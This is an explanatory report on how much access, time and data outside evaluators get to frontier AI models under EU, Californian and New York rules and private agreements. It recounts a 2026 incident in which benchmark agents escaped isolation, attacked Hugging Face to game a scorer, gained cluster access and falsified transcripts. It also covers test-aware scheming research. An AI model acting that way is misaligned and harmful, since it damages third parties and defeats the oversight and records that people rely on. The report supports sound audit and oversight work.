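Casper and colleagues made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor who can only send prompts has to guess which of an enormous number will cause trouble. With access to the internals, the auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them to search for a prompt that defeats the safeguards. Retraining the model can also bring out abilities it has learned not to display. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see material such as the training data and the company's own test results, because results from prompts alone are hard to interpret without it.

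Much of the evidence for this argument came from models whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. More recent experiments suggest that the benefit of such access also depends on the task. Seeing one hidden layer greatly improved the detection of lies, but white-box tools sometimes made AI auditors less successful.

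### Three levels of access

European rules call for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues tried to make the word more precise by separating access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combining these into three levels of access.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Queries, chains of thought, several checkpoints, a version without safety training, and the option to turn filters off | Also retraining on the evaluator's own data, next-token probabilities and the filters' responses | Also full access to activations, gradients and the filters themselves |
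| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, a list of safeguards and how well they perform | Also the methods behind the company's own tests | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

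Level 1 provides more access than the term "black-box" suggests. It includes turning off the filters and comparing checkpoints, which an ordinary customer can't do. Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 clearly feasible for the leading companies.

The time allowances fit the rest of the scheme less well. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators usually need more time to use deeper access, yet Level 2 guarantees no more days than Level 1. They add that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and mostly find obvious problems. Deeper access can partly compensate for a shorter evaluation by reducing the number of queries needed. But an evaluator who can only query the model would struggle to find a hidden trigger, even if given the whole training dataset to read.

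The levels describe a single evaluation, so they don't specify a notice period or a frequency. This becomes a problem when a company updates its models often. If it made ten minor updates a year and each had its own 20-day evaluation, the evaluations would take up 200 of roughly 250 working days. Either the evaluations would overlap or the company would have to decide which updates were too small to need one.

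### Audits with an expiry date

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what happens after an evaluation. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that customers, insurers and regulators know how much confidence to place in an audit of an AI company.

A Level 1 audit takes from a few weeks to a few months and examines one system, mostly through queries. The auditors largely take the company's word for anything they can't test. At Level 2, they spend months examining several systems with grey-box access, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests. At Level 3, a lead auditor stays for years, with white-box access and authority to examine any part of the company. Level 4 adds tamper-evident logs, checks on the computer hardware and several independent audit teams, in case the company is trying to deceive its auditors.

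Brundage and colleagues regard Level 1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all developers of leading models. They want the most advanced companies to reach Level 2 soon. In January 2026, they thought Level 3 was at least very difficult and Level 4 infeasible. For example, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested secure enclaves that would let each side keep its secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

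The paper roughly estimates that a Level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, Level 2 would cost $1 million or more, and the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a leading AI company. However, several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

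The levels also differ from Charnock and colleagues', which could confuse a regulator using both. A Level 1 audit includes the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for higher access levels.

Findings from audits at every level can go out of date within days or weeks. A company might give the model a new tool, relax a filter or send some customers' queries to a different model, and any of these changes could make an accurate finding misleading. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes materially.

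Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine each part of the company at a pace that matches how quickly it changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would run all the time to detect changes in the model's behaviour or settings. Brundage and colleagues do not settle how large a change must be to count as material, and they acknowledge that no consensus exists. An audit could lapse every week if the threshold is too low, while too high a threshold could leave customers relying on an audit of a system that no longer behaves the same way.

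Unannounced inspections appear only at Level 4. They would be useful at much lower levels, because they don't need any of the difficult technology that Level 4 involves. At Level 2, for example, an auditor could arrive without notice, pick ten recent changes to a model's safeguards and ask to see who approved them. Restaurant inspectors already learn a lot from unannounced visits using simple tools such as thermometers.

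Companies could also use internal auditors, who work for the company but report directly to its board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares several audit frequencies. In most industries, internal auditors review high-risk areas about once a year. The leading AI companies have released a major model roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between annual audits. A focused rapid review takes six to eight weeks, or around half the time between releases.

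Gomez and colleagues recommend annual audits for governance and other slow-changing areas, and consider more frequent audits of the models themselves. They found few examples of quarterly audits even in other high-risk industries, because each audit takes weeks of preparation, interviews and reporting. The people who answer auditors' questions may also be responsible for safety, so at some point more audits could leave them less time to fix what the auditors find.

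### The EU's power to examine a model

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator the right to demand access to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The regulator is the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The office's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

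Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model for two reasons. It can check whether a company is complying with the Act, if the information the office has requested is insufficient. It can also investigate a model that may pose risks across the EU, especially after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. Its request for access must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline.

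Once the European Commission has a reason to evaluate a model, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request access to everything that the company's own employees can see, including weights, source code and the computers that run the model. The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

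Two of its provisions deal with problems that private evaluators often face. The Commission can specify a minimum throughput, meaning how much text the model must process in a given time, so a company can't use a low rate limit to obstruct an evaluation. It can also make the company turn off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, so the company can't train on them.

The Act sets no schedule or quota for evaluations, so the AI Office could examine one company's models repeatedly and never examine another's. It can't surprise a company, because the written request and its deadline give notice. The regulation lets the Commission decide the length of that notice in each case. Even a short deadline would give staff time to switch on safeguards.

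The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate AI models. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. This protection is sensible, but there are few experts, and companies pay many of them for evaluations. A strict reading of the rule could exclude some of the people who know the models best.

The AI Office has begun by asking for documents, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also wants expert advice on embedded evaluations, in which outside assessors work inside the company, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Some agreements from autumn 2026 also provide for this arrangement.

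### Where the 20 business days come from

Regular outside testing in Europe depends mainly on a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission accepts adherence to the code as a way for companies to show compliance with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed.

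That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the most advanced models and is the source of the 20-business-day figure. It requires that evaluators have enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, and gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues sometimes overstate this by describing it as a minimum requirement. A company that allowed only ten days could still try to show that ten were enough, though it would have to explain why its case was unusual.

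Signatories must use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff before releasing an advanced model, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that, by the company's own comparison, is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on a set of quick benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must have no known features that would materially increase the risk. A company that hasn't looked for a new tendency to deceive won't know about one, so this exception could allow a model to skip outside evaluation despite having the kind of change that outside evaluators are best placed to find.

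The second exception applies if a company searches early but can't find a qualified evaluator. A public call for applications open for 20 business days would count as part of such a search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. Whether the exception applies depends partly on who counts as qualified, which the European Commission's AI Office has examined in a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

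The Code also requires companies to update their risk report on their most capable models at least every six months. Each update requires a full risk assessment, though companies can reuse earlier results that still hold. They can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will come out within a month, or if the model is as safe as one already assessed. A company that releases a better model every 110 days would often replace its best model before the six months were up, so the timing of outside testing would depend more on its releases than on the six-month deadline.

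A deliberate change to a model that seriously undermines the earlier case for safety can also require a new assessment before customers get the new version. Such a change is a better trigger than a fixed date, but it relies on the company to recognise which changes matter.

The Code lists chains of thought, activations, gradients and the model versions with the fewest safeguards as forms of access that may be appropriate. It also calls for enough computing power for long tests and repeat runs. However, it recommends limiting the rate of a model's output to protect unreleased weights from theft. The Code leaves each company to balance these aims, but the Commission can set a minimum speed for its own evaluations.

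After release, companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not train on the evaluators' questions without permission, and they normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are useful, but a six-week delay is more than a third of the time between major releases, so customers may not learn about a fault until well into the model's commercial life.

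The Code requires a company's report to the AI Office to include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Five examples can show whether a test makes sense, but if a model misbehaves in one answer out of 100, all five will be free of misbehavior about 95% of the time.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. When they release a new advanced model, they must also publish a report that covers, among other things, how far outside evaluators took part in assessing it. The law gives outsiders no right to test the model, so a company that used no outside evaluators could say so and still comply.

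SB 53 requires large developers to send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The summaries can cover models that the company never releases. However, the company writes them, and no inspector has to check them against the model.

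SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required an independent audit every year from 2026. The audit would have checked whether the company was complying with the law. Compliance changes more slowly than a model's behaviour, so it is better suited to an annual review.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's SB 53. Companies will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. Neither law sets a minimum for outside evaluators' access, time or queries. Faster reporting helps only with incidents that the company notices, and OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face attack while it was happening.

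### Researchers' access to online platforms

The EU already makes some technology companies open their systems to outsiders. Under its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to internal data from online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and X. The researchers must be studying risks to society, such as harm to children or elections. If the regulator approves the application, the platform has to provide the data.

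The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to give the researchers what they need. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. A similar rule would help AI evaluators. If a company refused to show them a model's activations, it would have to offer an alternative, such as running the evaluators' program on the company's own computers.

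The procedure is too slow for a model that changes within weeks. The regulator can take up to 80 working days to assess an application before the platform receives a request, so a researcher might wait four months or more. That delay may be acceptable for a study of several years of posts, but an AI company would probably have released another major model by then.

Enforcement is slower still. The Act separately requires platforms to let eligible researchers use publicly accessible data. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing such access. A delay that long makes a legal right to access worth much less. In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made their procedures for researchers too burdensome.

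Unlike the AI Act, the Digital Services Act sets a fixed schedule for outside scrutiny. Large platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. The auditors check whether the platform complies with the law, while the researchers choose their own questions.

| Rule | Frequency | Notice to the company | Time for evaluators | Depth and volume |
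|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, evaluations by the AI Office | No schedule or quota | Written request with a deadline | Decided case by case | Up to employees' level of access, with a minimum speed if necessary |
| EU Code of Practice | Before release, after major changes and at least every six months, with exceptions | No rule | 20 business days as an example | "Adequate" access and computing power |
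| SB 53 | No outside evaluations required | No rule | No minimum | No minimum |
| RAISE Act | No outside evaluations required | No rule | No minimum | No minimum |
| Digital Services Act, researchers' data access | When a researcher applies | 15 days to ask for changes | Depends on the project | Data needed for the project |

### How long testers have had

Most outside testing so far has been done under private contracts. Brundage and colleagues point out that the public rarely sees the terms, and that companies can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The record of how much time testers had is therefore patchy, and comes mainly from the companies' own reports, evaluators and journalists.

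The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4 but was giving some testers of o3 less than a week. METR had longer, with about three weeks for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and four weeks for GPT-5 later that year. Charnock and colleagues report one week of outside access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but elsewhere in the same paper they put the time for Sonnet 4.5 at less than a week.

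| Model | Released | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various | About six months |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |
| o3 | April 2025 | Some other testers | Less than a week |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Four weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute | One week or less |

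All of these releases came before the AI Office could enforce the Act. Of the 2025 releases in the table, only GPT-5 met the Code's example of 20 business days, with four weeks of access for METR. Charnock and colleagues, writing a few months later, found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more time than that. Their Access Level 1, which they present as the minimum under the Code, would therefore give testers more time than many had received.

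Outside testers of the same model can also get different amounts of time. Some had three weeks to test o3 before its release, and others had only a few days. A company could truthfully say that outsiders tested the model without revealing this difference. Reports on new models should state how long each tester had, which version they tested and how many queries they could send.

Extra time is probably more valuable for designing tests than for running them. At 10,000 queries a day for a week, an evaluator has a 95% chance of seeing misbehaviour that occurs once in about 23,000 queries. Four weeks would extend this to one in about 93,000, but a company could achieve the same by quadrupling the rate limit for one week. A higher rate limit won't help an evaluator who has not yet thought of the right test, however. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous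 capabilities came to light only after two months. This is a single anonymous account, but it suggests that even 20 business days can be too few for an unfamiliar model.

### Reading the chain of thought by ration

A developer can also give an inspector deeper access but limit its volume. In 2025 OpenAI let Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, see the chains of thought of o3 and o4-mini, while ordinary customers see at most a summary. But OpenAI limited the rate at which Apollo could view them, so Apollo could examine only a limited number of cases.

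The two organisations were testing whether training could stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that the training reduced covert actions by o3 from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. The chains of thought showed that the models often recognised that they were being tested, and further experiments found that this recognition itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests, although the training would have looked almost completely successful from the outputs alone.

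A limit on how many chains of thought an evaluator can read matters more when the revealing ones are rare. If half of a model's chains of thought mention a test, an evaluator who reads 100 at random can estimate that share to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to show that the results need caution. If only one in 1,000 reveals a plan to deceive, the evaluator has to read about 3,000 to be reasonably sure of finding one, which would take a month at 100 a day.

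Evaluators who read only the runs that ended badly would save time, but they would miss a model that behaved well because it had noticed the test. It would be better to let the evaluator's software search every chain of thought on the company's computers and send back only the passages it flags as suspicious. The evaluator could then use the reading allowance to check those and a random sample of the rest.

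## The six-day investigation at OpenAI in 2026

In 2025 OpenAI limited how many chains of thought Apollo Research could read. A year later it gave three outside investigators more than a thousand chains of thought from agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and raised the investigators' rate limit twice while they worked. The investigators submitted a draft after each visit, so the drafts show what they knew before and after each increase in access.

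The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a hacking test that OpenAI restarted on July 7, 2026. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but on July 8 some that were stuck set up a shared message board and got onto the internet. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. By July 13 the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe,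 according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. After a security alert on July 19, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and it told the public on July 21.

### The terms

OpenAI and the investigators agreed terms on July 29. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The investigators took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

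The agreement let the investigators ask seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the last question. The agreement excluded three topics that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

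OpenAI set the date range for the transcripts, June 26 to July 13. It chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator control of an internal software service that day, and July 13 because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. But nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later.

The investigators could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but it ruled out the most direct experiments, such as giving the model solvable versions of the same tasks to see whether it would still cheat.

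OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a description of the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 raw excerpts from chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 of these to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

Wijk and colleagues did get one useful protection, a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI removed anything important that the text does not mention. They state that it did not. They also mark the places where OpenAI did remove relevant material, such as details of how the main model was trained and used. Without such a statement, a reader can't tell whether a company has cut a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

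### Three visits

The original plan allowed one visit of two days. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice.

| | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | July 29 (evening) to 31 | August 5 to 6 | August 15 to 16 |
| Rate limit, tokens a minute | 40 million | 180 million | 400 million |
| Agent transcripts | About 80, later about 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 |
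| Message board | Partial copy, then all 1.2 million entries late on the last day | All entries | All entries |
| Share of relevant agent activity in the transcripts | Unknown | About 30%, as estimated afterwards | A little over 90% |

After their first visit, the investigators had a partial draft and interviews with about eight OpenAI researchers. They did not know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts or how many were missing, and they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. On August 3 they asked for broader data but offered to publish without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying that the full data would take much longer to collect, and invited them back to clear up their questions.

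During the second visit, the investigators worked out roughly when each agent had acted, reassembled files that agents had posted in fragments, and began tracing messages to the agents that wrote them. The tracing showed that their transcripts were incomplete. Of 100 messages picked at random, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author in their transcripts for only three. OpenAI later identified the author for six. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated the true coverage at roughly 30%.

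OpenAI had assembled the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of particular weaknesses and of Hugging Face's internal systems. This method may overrepresent the agents that did the hacking and miss many that planned or gave advice. After the second visit, the investigators still did not know how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that matched a search for the message board. The investigators repeated their test with another 100 randomly chosen messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and found the likely author of six more.

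With nearly complete transcripts, the investigators could follow assignments from one agent to another and work out how the large projects had developed. They also corrected a basic misreading. A word that appeared all over the message board, which they had taken for the name of a project phase, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

On the third visit, the investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7% of the total. According to Cotra in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, they discovered this on their second-to-last day, after they had sent OpenAI two drafts. The falsifications they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out others that were harder to detect.

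### Time, data and speed

The transcripts were the same on the first and second visits, so comparing those visits comes closest to showing the value of extra time. The investigators improved their methods. For instance, they worked out a way to estimate when the agents had acted, because OpenAI said it could not recover the exact times quickly enough. In one test, the estimates were off by a median of 12 seconds, though the worst was off by about nine hours. But the comparison is imperfect because the rate limit also more than quadrupled, and the full message board had arrived only at the end of the first visit.

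More data made the biggest difference on the third visit. The investigators could not have counted 700 attackers by reading 285 transcripts more carefully. They may not have needed the new data to discover the falsified records, though. They found the first examples while following up an older search for deception, then designed a new search for falsified records. A few more days with the old transcripts might have been enough, if those transcripts contained any examples.

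The value of a higher rate limit is easier to calculate. The investigators' main tool was a sweep, in which an AI model read every transcript in search of one kind of behaviour. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, one sweep would take 6.5 billion tokens. That is about 2 hours 40 minutes at the first limit of 40 million tokens a minute, or 16 minutes at the last limit of 400 million. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set, which would have taken just over three hours at the last limit. At the first, they would have taken about 32 hours, or two-thirds of a two-day visit, not counting the time needed to follow up the results.

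By the end, however, the investigators could produce results faster than they could read them. They did not have time to absorb much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps, those on joint projects, team structures and the evasion of security checks. An extra day would probably have helped them more than another increase in the rate limit.

OpenAI also gave the investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters against hacking. These filters, a limit nobody had negotiated, interfered with the analysis because the transcripts were full of hacking. The investigators describe this version as crucial to their work. An agreement that specified only days, data and tokens could have left them with a model that was unable to analyze the evidence.

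The gaps between visits were useful too. The investigators could not ask for the right transcripts until they had found out what was missing, and OpenAI then needed time to collect them. Six consecutive days might therefore have produced less than the three two-day visits did. Other access agreements could guarantee a return visit instead of a longer first one.

The original terms were too tight for this incident. The investigators wrote at the time that they couldn't reach firm conclusions, and later data showed that they had been missing most of the activity. This single case can't show how many days or tokens an investigation generally needs, because several limits changed at once and no second team worked under the original terms for comparison.

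Greater access also changed the public account of why the agents attacked. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had gone to extreme lengths to find solutions to the test. The investigators found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they mistakenly believed it would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledges repeating the earlier explanation. In its August account, OpenAI still calls the search for solutions a primary driver but agrees that many agents continued after they already had the answer. This matters for prevention because locking away the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them.

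### Leaving the reading to AI

A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 years of full-time work to read 6.5 billion tokens. The investigators therefore had to rely on AI agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of other agents. These produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked it and read selected passages themselves, but even short excerpts were hard to understand without a lot of context.

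Some of the errors were ordinary mistakes, like the data missing from a draft figure. The sweep for falsified records also missed several cases, including one involving the agent that started the message board, so the count of 96 transcripts is probably too low.

More worryingly, the AI readers tended to side with the attackers. One described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. When the investigators asked another to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the act was, because other agents on the message board had approved it. A higher rate limit doesn't correct this bias. It lets investigators collect more readings from the same lenient reader, and they may mistake agreement among those readings for confirmation.

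GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigators' work a "slop-vestigation", after the slang for careless AI output, because they relied so heavily on AI.

Wijk and colleagues think that better instructions would have prevented some of the errors, and that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of them. Having a second AI model, from a different developer, read the transcripts would have been another useful check. Hugging Face used open-source models to reconstruct the attack on its side, so the method was available. OpenAI could have run an open-source model on its own computers, keeping the transcripts inside the company. Two models might still make the same mistakes, but a model that was not involved in the attack would have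 been less likely to excuse it.

### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI describes the METR and Redwood inquiry as independent. Critics reply that OpenAI chose the dates, approved the questions, could cut the text and will decide whether to invite the same people again. In September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had restricted the information available to the investigators.

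The dates are the hardest of these terms to defend. Between July 13 and July 19, after the agreed period, agents broke further into OpenAI's systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers. This was arguably the most dangerous part of the episode, because control of such a cluster could help agents keep running unnoticed. Platformer calls OpenAI's discussion of it minimal.

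The list of questions left gaps even within the agreed dates. On June 27 a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. An independent account of that decision might have been as useful as any finding about the agents, but all seven questions concerned the models and the test rather than the people supervising them.

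Wijk and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism in their report. They call the exercise an excellent precedent, because OpenAI brought outsiders in while its own inquiry was under way, gave them unredacted transcripts and answered their questions. They also worried that their work might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators after future incidents. They acknowledge that this worry affected their judgement calls on drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

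That admission is to their credit, but it also supports the critics' main point. An investigator who needs to be invited back has a reason to soften the report, even if the company never asks for that, and readers can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

Still, the investigators had little power to insist on better terms. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to make this much detail public. If the investigators had refused the July terms, OpenAI would probably have written a report alone, and the account of the agents' motive might not have been corrected. Accepting narrow terms and then pressing for more worked well here. OpenAI handed over the larger set of transcripts after the investigators showed, with a test it could repeat, that the smaller set was inadequate. OpenAI also didn't delay the results, which came out on August 26, ten days after the last visit.

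The concern about future invitations applies only while access is voluntary. A law could require an outside investigation after any incident above a certain severity, as many countries do after plane crashes, so investigators would not depend on being invited. Companies could also agree on terms before anything goes wrong, when they don't know which dates or questions would embarrass them. Several companies made standing agreements with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026, so the July terms did not end such invitations, though one case is not enough to tell whether harsher terms would have.

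## Evaluators working inside AI companies

The August investigators could return to OpenAI only when the company invited them. In the months that followed, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised some outsiders, known as embedded evaluators, a more permanent place and access close to that of staff. A quota on visits hardly matters for evaluators who work inside the company. The important limits are on which systems they can open, whom they can talk to and what they can publish.

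### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Outsiders would need a way to check that a company had done so. Amodei proposed that each leading company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and said Anthropic would give evaluators this access whatever its rivals did.

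OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on September 12, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, because a payroll clerk and a head of research have different access. In an open letter on September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of watchdog groups that includes METR, proposed a tighter standard: evaluators should have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as a company's internal assessor, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The Forum also wanted evaluators to be able to reach the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation, and wanted each company to host several evaluators with different specialities. Dozens of people signed the letter, including the computer scientists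 Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some of the coalition's members stood to get the evaluation work, but most of these conditions would make evaluations harder to influence regardless of who did them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic also signed that month, commits companies to much less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the clause as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could arguably keep that pledge by paying for a short test before each release, which several companies were already doing.

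The negotiations that followed were mostly about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. OpenAI had also published principles for assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before the findings came out, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal for a security hole that an attacker could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the company broke one of its own rules, which nobody else could exploit.

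### Two sets of terms

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have almost the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). It can, however, require some redactions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

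A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are best documented.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
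| Open to them | Internal tools and systems, close to what the company's risk team uses | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and many old transcripts |
| Questions | METR controls its methods and conclusions | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert oversight | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
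| What the company can remove | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about it | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which requests OpenAI refused |

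METR's work at OpenAI starts with the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. It can choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within that run. Goodfire studies the internals of models and will help OpenAI watch and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it isn't inspection, because Goodfire is mainly helping the developer.

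These periods are short for work described as embedded. Transluce's six-week pilot is closer to a long visit, since it lasts less than half the average gap of 110 days between major releases. Apollo's four months should overlap with at least one release if OpenAI keeps to that pace. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

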